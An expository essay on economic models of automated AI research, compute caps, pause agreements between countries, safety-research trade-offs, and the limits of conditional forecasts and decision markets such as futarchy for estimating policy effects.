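Research labour can be modelled as H + (A × I)/c, where H is the number of human researchers, I is the inference compute available to run AI researchers, A is algorithmic efficiency, and c is the compute one AI researcher would need if A were 1. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. A law that halves the number of chips cuts its research labour from 10,000 to 5,500. Before automation, the same law would have left its research labour at 1,000.

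### Substitutes and complements

Researchers also need experimental compute, E, to test their ideas. Economists often combine two inputs with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function:

R = [(1 − w) E^((σ−1)/σ) + w L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort and w is the weight on labour. The number σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. The inputs are *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the function becomes E^(1−w) × L^w.

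Plausible arguments support both cases. Extra researchers can design experiments more carefully and choose better ones, which saves compute. But they eventually have to test their ideas, which uses compute however many researchers there are.

The table shows how much research effort falls if a law halves experimental compute but not labour. Compute and labour have equal weights and start out equal, and then AI researchers multiply the labour. The value 2.58 is one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation and the economy.

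| σ | Labour as now | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.61 | 32% | 44% | 49% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2.58 | 27% | 11% | 3% |

With today's labour, three of the four rows give almost the same result. A researcher who measured the effect of a chip shortage perfectly might find a loss of about 30 percent and still not know whether the loss after automation would be 3 percent or 49 percent. Automation doesn't change σ or w here, but it does change the elasticity of research with respect to compute, which depends on the amount of labour.

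The table assumes that the law doesn't limit the chips that run AI researchers. If it halves those chips too, and people contribute little to research by then, both inputs halve. Research effort then halves for any value of σ, because the CES function has constant returns to scale. After automation, the effect of a cap may therefore depend less on σ than on whether the cap covers inference.

### Four laboratories and two answers

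Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For a laboratory that minimises its costs, the CES function implies

ln(E / H) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

so σ is the slope of a regression. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the two are good substitutes, laboratories should have responded with a large increase in compute per researcher. The regression uses 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year, and gives each laboratory its own constant.

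They also tried a version in which research depends on how many near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. With C as training compute, that number is

N = x × E / C

where x is the saving from small experiments. A laboratory that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its frontier model has an x of 1,000. Replacing E with N in the CES function adds the term (1 − σ) × ln C to the regression.

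The estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) with raw compute as the input and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) with frontier experiments as the input. σ cannot be negative in the theory, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. The estimates differ because the price of an operation fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages as frontier models grew.

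Adding training compute to the regression lowered the estimate of σ substantially, which counts against the raw-compute version, because under that version the estimate should have stayed about the same. But the frontier-experiments version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every laboratory and year, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes E/C constant and puts training compute on both sides of the regression. The regression fits closely, with an R² of 0.98, but its estimate of σ comes entirely from how staff numbers moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

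The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, falling to 1.49 with only the data since 2020 and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call their checks qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 would make compute and labour complements rather than substitutes. Laboratories also bought more compute because they found that larger models worked better, and the regression counts those purchases as a response to falling prices. Using local wages as an instrument gave estimates of 2.77 and 0.13, close to the original pair. The instrument could correct for some influences on what a laboratory pays its staff, but not for the discovery that larger models worked better.

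A compute cap could be weak even if the second estimate, rather than the first, is right. In the frontier-experiments version, a cap that halves both E and C leaves N unchanged. Laboratories would train smaller models, run correspondingly smaller experiments and improve their algorithms as fast as before. Only a cap that reduced research compute relative to training compute would slow algorithmic progress. The near-zero σ implies that extra researchers achieve little without more frontier experiments, but it does not determine how a cap affects the number of experiments.

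Tom Davidson responds to the worry about compute bottlenecks by arguing that laboratories can extrapolate from small experiments. In these equations, x represents this ability to extrapolate. A fixed x, however large, changes neither σ nor the long-run outcome, so Davidson's point matters most if AI systems doing research become better at extrapolating than people are. If they learned to get the same information from runs half as large, x would double, enough to offset a halving of research compute. Better algorithms in general don't have this effect, because they make the experiments and the frontier model more efficient by the same factor.

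### Returns to research

A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in compute or human staff. Whether it can happen depends on σ and on φ, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The Jones equation applies again, with research effort R in place of experimental compute:

dA/dt = κ × R^λ × A^(1−φ)

Here κ is again a constant, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The ratio r = λ/φ is the *returns to research*, the number of doublings of efficiency from each doubling of cumulative research effort. After full automation, with compute fixed, Whitfill and Wu find that growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

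- If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1. AI labour can grow without limit and make up for the missing compute.
- If σ equals 1, w × r has to exceed 1, because only the labour part of research effort grows.
- If σ is below 1, φ has to be negative. Fixed experimental compute puts a ceiling on R, so progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find. A constant human staff could then cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

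Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Ho and Whitfill produced the last two, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. Their estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute was about 0.95.

These figures apply if labour and compute grow together or if compute doesn't matter. Ho and Whitfill put labour's weight at about a third. If σ is 1 and compute is fixed, the figures are multiplied by this weight, so 1.89 falls to 0.63 and 0.95 to 0.32, and neither is high enough for an explosion.

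Both of Ho and Whitfill's measures of research effort also leave out ideas from outside AI companies. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would raise r. However, the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. In the model, doubling the number of researchers a hundred times would produce almost unlimited progress within minutes, but real experiments take time to finish.

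### Capability and efficiency

In the Jones equation, enough weak researchers are equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli replaces this with a model in which research consists of many complementary tasks, and AI can do only some of them. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is the work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

Neither kind of improvement is enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost for free, but human researchers still have to do the rest, and they limit the total. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks, so the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. Each kind of progress therefore has its own condition:

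efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff > 1

capability returns = k × s × growth of time horizon / ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff) > 1

k describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.31 from the human completion times of 96 of METR's tasks. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research that people still do. The share of horizon growth due to software, s, is 0.46, a value taken from the compute-driven model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

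With Tadepalli's central inputs, the efficiency returns are 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45. Both exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws from the input ranges. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. He considers the finding that efficiency is the bottleneck more robust, as it held in 80 percent of draws. He concludes that regulation to slow frontier AI could target efficiency before capability. At the central estimate, a 6 percent cut in the efficiency returns would prevent an explosion.

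The 6 percent means little on its own, because the 95 percent interval for the efficiency returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the required cut could be anything from nothing to 60 percent. Estimates from different sources vary even more. Inference prices imply that efficiency grew at a logarithmic rate of 1.17 a year, while the innovations in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments that help equally at every scale imply 0.09. With staff growing at 0.86 a year, these rates would give efficiency returns of 1.36 and 0.10.

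The ratio also attributes all efficiency gains to growth in research staff, just as the compute-driven model attributed them all to compute. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which was also growing. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates and weights, his efficiency figure would give returns of 0.80 to staff and compute together. If compute stopped growing and σ were 1, only about 0.27 of that 0.80 would remain. Tadepalli describes the paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, not a full account of compute.

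Neither condition depends on the amount of compute. In the model, halving a laboratory's inference compute leaves it with fewer AI researchers and slows its progress, but doesn't change whether it meets the conditions. A one-time cut in compute could therefore delay an explosion but not prevent one. This result depends on leaving experiments out of the model. With σ below 1 in the CES function, a fixed stock of experimental compute would stop the acceleration unless ideas got easier to find.

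### Evidence on the strength of the feedback

AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings and published only the overall shares. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in the same month, but people still had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

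A share of tasks is not a speedup. In Tadepalli's model, if AI does a share α of the work, research can speed up by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

even with unlimited AI labour. For a share of 26 percent, the limit is 1.35-fold if tasks are perfect complements, 2.2-fold with σ at 0.61, and 5.9-fold with σ at 0.83, the top of GATE's range. The true figure is probably lower, because people supervise the work that Claude leads and because experiments still have to run.

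Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish capability from efficiency in their work on recursive self-improvement, but they focus on *reduced-form* elasticities, which measure how much one quantity responds to another without modelling each step in between. This approach is close to Marschak's Maxim. A laboratory could estimate such an elasticity by withdrawing AI tools from randomly chosen teams and comparing their results with those of the other teams. The estimate would apply to today's tools and supply of compute. Tadepalli's approach needs more assumptions, but it lets him use historical data and ask what happens as the share of automated work rises.

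### Borrowed and judged parameters

A modeller can predict the effect of slower compute growth by changing the path of compute and rerunning the model. In models with complementary inputs, the result depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between those inputs. Tadepalli reports that GATE and similar growth models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on economy-wide estimates of how capital substitutes for labour. It is unclear why those estimates should apply to compute and AI researchers.

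The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies more on judgment. It forecasts the time from an "Automated Coder", which does all of a laboratory's software engineering, to AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Its worked example for regulators puts this *takeoff period* at 18 months. The group's published forecasts for the period have medians of 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years (Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*).

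The 18-month figure assumes that a laboratory runs at full speed, dividing its compute as usual and facing no regulation. It is therefore an estimate of only the outcome without the intervention, and a causal effect also depends on the outcome with it. Laboratories paused some of their training in 2026 without any law, so even an unregulated laboratory might not run at full speed. In that case, comparing a regulated path with the full-speed path would attribute to the law delays that would have happened anyway.

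### The research elasticity

For the other half, Gan adds an equation for how progress responds to compute:

pace of progress = p(F) × (research compute)^ε

F is an index of capability that runs from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period, and p(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold as AI improves. The *research elasticity* ε has an assumed value of 0.5. Halving research compute therefore multiplies the rate of progress at a given capability by 0.5^0.5, or about 0.71, which is a slowdown of 29 percent. The slowdown would be 50 percent with ε at 1 and 16 percent with ε at 0.25.

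These percentages are a poor guide to how long a policy delays the end of the takeoff period. The table gives the delay that Gan's equation implies for three policies that start on the first day. As in the paper, compute otherwise doubles every six months. For each elasticity, the full-speed takeoff period still lasts 18 months.

| ε | Halve research compute once | Freeze research compute | Pause research for 12 months while compute keeps growing |
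|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.6 months | 5.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 0.5 | 4.1 months | 13.7 months | 5.2 months |
| 1 | 5.4 months | 42.6 months | 2.8 months |

The ranking of the policies depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.25, a one-year pause delays the endpoint longer than a permanent freeze on compute does. At 1, the freeze delays it 15 times as long as the pause, because a laboratory that resumes with four times the compute quickly makes up the research it missed. Halving compute once never delays the endpoint by more than six months, because compute doubles again in that time.

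The feedback from better AI to faster research, p(F), has no effect on these delays once the full-speed period is fixed at 18 months. It does affect how far behind a restricted laboratory is on a given date. With ε at 0.5 and compute frozen, the restricted laboratory's capability index at month 18 is 0.31 with the feedback and 0.57 without it, while an unrestricted laboratory's is 1. Judged by the gap in capability, the freeze would therefore seem much stronger with feedback, although the delay is the same.

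### How long an agreement lasts

Gan uses the equation to study a joint pause by two countries. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, copying fades as in the earlier model, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

During a joint pause, the capability gap between the two countries stays the same, but both countries' compute keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumes research therefore catches up faster the later it starts, which leaves the other country less time to notice and respond. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

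More monitoring can deter cheating, at a cost. Suppose that inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, and that the victim has w months to respond. The cheater gets away with it with probability e^(−mw). In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2, and an open race, which follows if the cheater is caught, 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

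2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

which means that m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and a country will pay at most 1.5, the gain from complying instead of racing. So m can't exceed 0.056, and w has to be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, and from then on the agreement can't hold.

If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the date would move to month 10.9. An agreement that froze compute during the pause would stop the catch-up time from shrinking. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

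Gan derives a formula for the last month in which an agreement between two equally capable countries can hold, which also depends on the elasticity, ε. If a cheater needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, the last month is 12.4 when ε is 0.5. With the same payoffs, it is month 7.8 when ε is 1 and month 21.9 when ε is 0.25.

The direction of these effects is more credible than the dates. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says no evidence guides its values for how much countries care about survival and control. The paper also treats being overtaken as decisive in itself, even though the leader in the main example still reaches the final milestone first.

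### Ceilings, deadlines and safety research

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines when a regulator can both keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and limit the delay to development. The answer depends on how much each month of safety research reduces the risk.

In the calibrated scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without any safety research, so the risk has to be halved 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a laboratory puts all its compute into safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the 18-month takeoff period and a year's delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

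Gan also constructs a policy that works when productivity is 0.69 times the assumed level. The laboratory does only safety research for a year and then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can match the old pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. Under this policy, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

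Growing compute makes a pause more useful here but gives a cheater a head start in the joint pause, and neither paper includes both effects. A government that froze compute to make an international agreement last longer would also remove the spare compute this policy needs.

The assumed productivity of safety research comes from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a 75 percent risk at full speed and a 40 percent risk under a system of safety cases. Gan treats the second as the result of a 12-month pause and works backwards to the productivity this implies. If the group had said 60 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would require at least about 31.5 months of safety research to meet the same ceiling. Only 30 months are available, so no rule would allow both promises to be kept, even at the assumed productivity. Gan describes the numbers as judgments, not estimates, and concludes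 that regulators most need a measurement of how much safety research reduces risk.

The comparison between kinds of rule depends less on the calibration. Under a rule that sets how a laboratory divides its compute, the dates in the model are fixed, and the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Under a ceiling on risk, the length of the delay depends on that productivity instead. The ceiling in the scenario delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter.

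### What an extra year or two requires

According to Gan's summary, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that slowing AI progress could give a year or two more for alignment, interpretability and testing. To check this claim about an intervention's effect, one needs to know how AI would progress without the slowdown, the research elasticity, how compute would grow during the slowdown, and how rivals would respond.

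In Gan's scenario, delaying the final milestone by one year requires an initial pause of about 23 months, because growing compute lets the laboratory make up some of the lost time afterwards. A two-year delay requires a pause of about 39 months. The pause needed for a one-year delay is 18 months with ε at 0.25 and 28 months with ε at 1. A leader that paused alone for 23 months would lose its lead, since the follower catches up in 12 months. A joint pause of 23 months would outlast the agreement in Gan's main example, which can hold only until month 18.9.

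A steady slowdown is easier to sustain. Cutting the share of the leader's compute that goes to capability research from 50 percent to 7.7 percent also delays the final milestone by a year. In Gan's calibration, the leader stays ahead as long as the share is at least about 0.9 percent.

Most of the 12 extra months come before the laboratory reaches the upper half of the capability range. At full speed, it covers that half in the last 2.9 months. With the research share at 7.7 percent, it takes 3.8 months, so less than one extra month falls in the period with the most capable models, when Gan's scenario has three quarters of the danger. Safety research from the earlier months would still help if it carried over to those models, but researchers would have little more time to test the models.

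Slowing down late would provide that time, but could let a rival catch up when both have very capable systems. In Gan's simulations where a follower races at full speed, a monthly limit on risk that slows the leader late raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent.

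## Conditional forecasts by experts and markets

Gan's model depends on several numbers that forecasters estimated by judgment. A regulator could skip the model and ask forecasters how likely a dangerous capability is by 2030 if governments agree to pause AI development, and how likely it is if they don't. Forecasting websites, expert surveys and betting markets use questions of this form. The answers are conditional forecasts, P(Y | X), and the gap between them can differ greatly from the policy's effect.

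### How conditional questions work

The forecasting website Metaculus asks conditional questions in pairs. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* calls the condition the parent question and the outcome the child question. In one pair, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have 5 percent of the search market by March 2024. The child was whether Alphabet, Google's owner, would be worth less than a trillion dollars by 2025. Users gave this a 56 percent chance if Bing reached 5 percent. That figure may not measure how much Bing's growth would hurt Alphabet, because a decline in Google's search engine could both help Bing and lower Alphabet's value.

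Metaculus ran the *Conditional Cup*, a tournament with 50 questions, from October 2023 to December 2024. For each question, it asked for one forecast if a condition was met and another if it was not. Metaculus also allows the forecasted outcome to be a number, as long as the condition is a yes-or-no question. A forecaster could therefore give one distribution for the time horizon with a compute cap and another without it.

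Once the parent question has an answer, the website can score only one branch. A common way to score a forecast is the quadratic rule:

score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities)

A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. The scoring rule is *strictly proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. This also holds for each forecast in a conditional pair if the forecast doesn't affect whether the condition occurs. Expert surveys usually ask for the same two probabilities and report the median of each, often without scoring the answers.

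Market prices can give a conditional probability. In *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson uses the example of one contract that pays a dollar if the United States moves troops and war follows, and another that pays a dollar if it moves troops at all. If the contracts cost 6 and 20 cents, the implied probability of war given a troop movement is 6/20, or 30 percent. The price of a *called-off bet* on war gives this probability directly, because traders get their money back if the troops don't move.

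A market for one branch is enough to calculate the other. Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, does this for a market in which people bet internet points on nuclear war. Traders put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other markets gave a 5 percent chance of a no-fly zone and a 6 percent chance of a nuclear launch overall, so

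P(launch | no zone) = (0.06 − 0.05 × 0.18) / 0.95 = 0.054

A launch was thus 3.3 times as likely with a no-fly zone as without one. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, thinks traders probably expected a no-fly zone to raise the risk. But the prices could have been the same even if the zone itself were harmless, because declaring one would have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought.

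### A pause that appears to raise the risk

Suppose that AI progress is either fast or slow, that forecasters can't yet tell which, and that governments are more likely to pause development if it is fast. In this example, the milestone is a dangerous capability that regulators hope to delay past a certain date.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of a pause | 40% | 5% |
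| Probability of the milestone without a pause | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of the milestone with a pause | 70% | 10% |

A pause lowers the risk by 10 points in both cases. The overall probability of a pause is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 22.5 percent. Most pauses happen when progress is fast, so someone who learns of a pause should raise the probability of fast progress from 50 percent to 0.20/0.225, or 89 percent. Someone who learns that there was no pause should lower it to 0.30/0.775, or 39 percent. The conditional forecasts are then

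P(milestone | pause) = 0.89 × 0.70 + 0.11 × 0.10 = 63%

P(milestone | no pause) = 0.39 × 0.80 + 0.61 × 0.20 = 43%

A regulator who reads these as effects will conclude that a pause raises the risk by 20 points. If someone imposed a pause without regard to the speed of progress, the probability of fast progress would stay at 50 percent:

P(milestone | do(pause)) = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 40%

P(milestone | do(no pause)) = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 50%

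The 20-point gap is the sum of a true effect of −10 points and a selection effect of +30 points. The selection effect arises because, without a pause, the milestone would be more likely in the cases where governments pause (73 percent) than in the other cases (43 percent).

Selection can hide the benefit of a pause even if governments are only about twice as likely to pause when progress is fast. If the chance of a pause is 5 percent under slow progress and 9.5 percent under fast progress, the two conditional forecasts are equal.

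A forecaster who entered 40 and 50 percent instead of 63 and 43, hoping to inform the regulator about the effect, would lose about 0.03 points on average under the quadratic rule, so forecasters who care about their scores will learn not to do this.

### Hanson's proposal

Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use conditional markets to choose between policies. He later extended the idea to government under the name *futarchy*. In *Futarchy*, he describes a system in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people would bet on its future value with and without a proposed policy. The policy would become law if market prices clearly indicated that it would raise welfare.

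He favors markets because people who know something make money in them and people who don't lose it. He points out that orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts and that betting markets at Hewlett-Packard predicted printer sales better than the company's official forecasts did. Both are examples of plain forecasting, though, and a market can be excellent at that while its conditional prices provide little information about the effects of interventions.

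Conversation notes published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2014) list some smaller uses. An aid agency could fund the projects that traders expect to reduce mortality the most. Hanson also wanted markets on the share price of each Fortune 500 company, conditional on whether its chief executive left in the next quarter.

In the chief-executive case, a falling share price can cause the dismissal. Betting on what the price will be long after the decision date removes this reverse causation, but not confounding. Dynomight imagines a company with a bad chief executive and a new billionaire owner who may hate him. If the owner fires him, traders will suspect the owner also plans to ruin the company out of spite, so the share price conditional on firing may be low even though firing him would help.

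The pseudonymous writer Anders_H had made the general point in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In the example given there, the choice of president doesn't affect the risk of a nuclear attack, but the probability of an attack conditional on each candidate winning still differs. Decision markets therefore resemble *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that this confounding can persist because traders profit from betting on an organisation's underlying prospects, while the organisation is harmed by the bad policies.

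### When the market makes the decision

Selection can persist even if the decision maker promises to follow the market, which prevents the hidden motives of a billionaire or a government from influencing the choice. Dynomight gives an example with two coins in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Traders bet on both, the coin with the higher price is flipped, and bets on the other are cancelled.

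Coin A is the better choice, but traders may pay more for coin B. If someone discovers before the market closes that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. If someone discovers that it always lands heads, its buyers win. Let r be the probability that the truth comes out in time. B is flipped unless the truth comes out and is tails, so a contract on B is worth

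0.59 / (1 − 0.41r)

This price exceeds 60 cents when r is above about 0.04, and it is 74 cents at r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, even a trick coin with a 43 percent chance of always landing heads would be priced above coin A. If nobody had found out which way the trick coin lands, the decision maker would then flip it and have a 17 percentage point lower chance of heads than with coin A.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money website Manifold, ran this market. The rules required that the truth about coin B be revealed a day before the close, so r was 1. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the site, traders drove B's price to 90 percent. Another user created a second set of markets to correct the price, but this didn't work. After the truth was revealed, however, the prices gave the right ranking in time for the decision.

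Dynomight then proposed a version with no safe final day. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market ends immediately and an equal chance that the truth about B comes out, so r is one half. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that prices in both versions would be badly biased and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set the prices but before someone makes the decision.

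His remedy is to split an open-ended choice into a series of dated ones. Just before each date on which the coin might be flipped, traders would bet on three options: coin A, coin B, or waiting. No news can arrive between this trading and the decision, so a contract on flipping B now is worth 59 cents. A government could similarly hold a market each month on whether to pause AI development now or wait. That would remove the bias caused by public news, but not the bias caused by information only the government has.

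Readers of Dynomight's essay also debated how much the bias matters for the final choice. One imagined a market on cancer treatments in which amputating the left leg is right for 1 patient in 100. Buyers risk little, because the market cancels their bets unless tests show that the patient needs the amputation, so the conditional price will be far above the treatment's value for a typical patient. The reader argued that the distortion disappears once an option is about to win, because buyers then risk losing money on a useless amputation. This is right if all the test results are already in, which is the condition Hanson's timing rule creates.

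The newsletter also describes a more favourable test. A Manifold user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against a market, using whichever move traders thought most likely to win the match as the market's move. Tumbles fixed his own move before each round's betting opened and could also bet until 12 hours before the end. The market won 4–3, but random moves would win such a match half the time, and the newsletter doesn't present it as a meaningful test either. Hanson hopes to run laboratory experiments on how best to make decisions from conditional prices.

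### Incentives to mislead

Forecasters who know that their answers will affect a decision may also lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. A prediction market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. Experts earn the amount by which they improve on the previous forecast's score, and the market cancels bets on the option the company rejects.

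If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert gets no reward because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the expert falsely reports that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse option, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 of a point under the quadratic rule for correcting the solar forecast.

No payment rule can fully solve this if some action is certain not to be chosen. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision market can be strictly proper if and only if every action always has some chance of being taken. If two experts disagree only about an action that will never be taken, they expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule can make both strictly prefer to report truthfully.

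Dynomight's own theorem applies the same logic to markets that refund bets if the final price is too low. Suppose two traders think the price is equally likely to end high or low. Both expect a 70 percent chance of heads if it ends high, but if it ends low, one expects 40 percent and the other 10. Their overall probabilities are 55 and 40 percent, but a contract is worth the same to both because bets are refunded if the price ends low.

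If every action does have a chance, Chen and colleagues show how to restore honesty. Let d be the probability with which the decision maker takes the action. The payment for a forecast about that action is

payment = ordinary score / d

and the market makes it only if the action is taken. The forecaster collects with probability d, so the expected payment is the ordinary score whatever d is. An expert no longer gains from steering the decision. In the solar example, honesty about both options becomes the best policy for an expert who considers only the current forecast, although someone who trades repeatedly might still mislead others early on and profit from correcting them later.

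The decision maker can keep d small for bad actions, but this raises the most the market may have to pay. The reward for improving a quadratic score is at most 2 points before the market divides it by d. If an action has a 5 percent chance of being chosen, the market may have to pay 40 points, and if it has a 0.1 percent chance, 2,000. The average payment stays the same, but the worst case grows without limit as d approaches zero. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) extends the approach to markets where people trade contracts. These traders don't need to know the decision rule, as long as they trust that every action has a chance of being chosen.

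These results have exceptions. If experts report at the same time without seeing one another's forecasts, they can't be sure which action the combined forecasts will favour. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that, under certain technical conditions, this uncertainty can replace random choice. Chen and colleagues also show that a decision maker can avoid randomising altogether by asking a single expert for a recommendation. For instance, an expert who receives a share of a company's profit does best by recommending the option with the highest expected profit. A regulator using this method would learn which policy the expert considers best, but not how large its effect would be. The regulator would need to know that to weigh the policy's benefit against drawbacks that the payment didn't account for.

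### Removing the selection

Lying and selection are separate problems. In the pause example everyone is honest, but the conditional forecasts still give the wrong direction for the pause's effect. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ, but says this happens only when the decision depends on information that prices don't include, and he considers large distortions rare. He suggests basing the decision directly on market prices or letting people with inside information trade, and announcing exactly when the decision will happen.

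In the pause example, the government knows more than the traders about the speed of progress. If officials shared what they knew, traders would put the probability of the milestone at 70 percent with a pause and 80 percent without one when progress is fast, and at 10 and 20 percent when it is slow. Either pair gives the right effect, a reduction of 10 percentage points. For this to work, traders need to know everything the government's decision depends on, but they don't need to know the truth about AI progress. Even this is difficult if the government's evidence comes from classified reports or a laboratory's unreleased models.

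Random choice removes the need to know what the decision depends on. Hanson suggests that an organisation randomly reject, say, 5 percent of the proposals it would otherwise accept, since cancelling a planned change is easier than making an unplanned one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without the change. The method should work if traders are almost sure that a proposal will pass, because any rejection is then likely to be random.

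One of his readers asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the decision being random. They would in the pause example, because random rejections would make up only 1.4 percent of the cases without a pause and would barely change the forecast for those cases, from 43.2 to 43.7 percent. A separate market for cases in which the government chose a pause and the lottery cancelled it would give a forecast of 73 percent. The forecast when the pause goes ahead is 63 percent, so the estimated effect would be −10 points, which is correct at least for situations in which governments want to pause.

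Dynomight's version covers all situations. The decision maker rolls a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker chooses freely, possibly by following the prices. If it lands on 20, the decision maker flips a coin to decide, and the bets count. Prices in the pause example would settle at 40 and 50 percent.

No government is likely to flip a coin over a worldwide pause, and traders wouldn't believe a promise to do so. Even with the milder lottery, bets on a cancelled pause would count only about 1 percent of the time, because a pause is 22.5 percent likely and the lottery cancels 5 percent of pauses. A trader who is sure that a 50-cent contract is worth 80 cents could expect to gain about 0.7 percent, roughly two months' interest in a savings account that pays 4 percent a year. An organiser could improve this by running many markets and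 announcing that all but one, chosen at random, will be cancelled, since traders could then use the same money in all of them.

Random selection suits repeated, moderate decisions better than a single large one. Dynomight suggests collecting proposals for a hundred expensive randomised trials, letting people bet on their results, and funding a random 5 percent. The bets on those 5 would count, and the prices for the other 95 would help choose which other trials to fund. An AI laboratory could do the same with a hundred proposed changes to its training methods.

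When nobody will randomise a decision, a very close vote can make the outcome nearly random. Hanson has proposed election markets in which bets count only if the vote is that close. A market on a bill limiting compute could likewise count bets only if the bill passes or fails by one vote. Dynomight warns that a close result can have effects of its own. For example, developers might expect a law that barely passed to be repealed, and the law would then have a smaller effect than a popular one.

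### Asking experts for the effect

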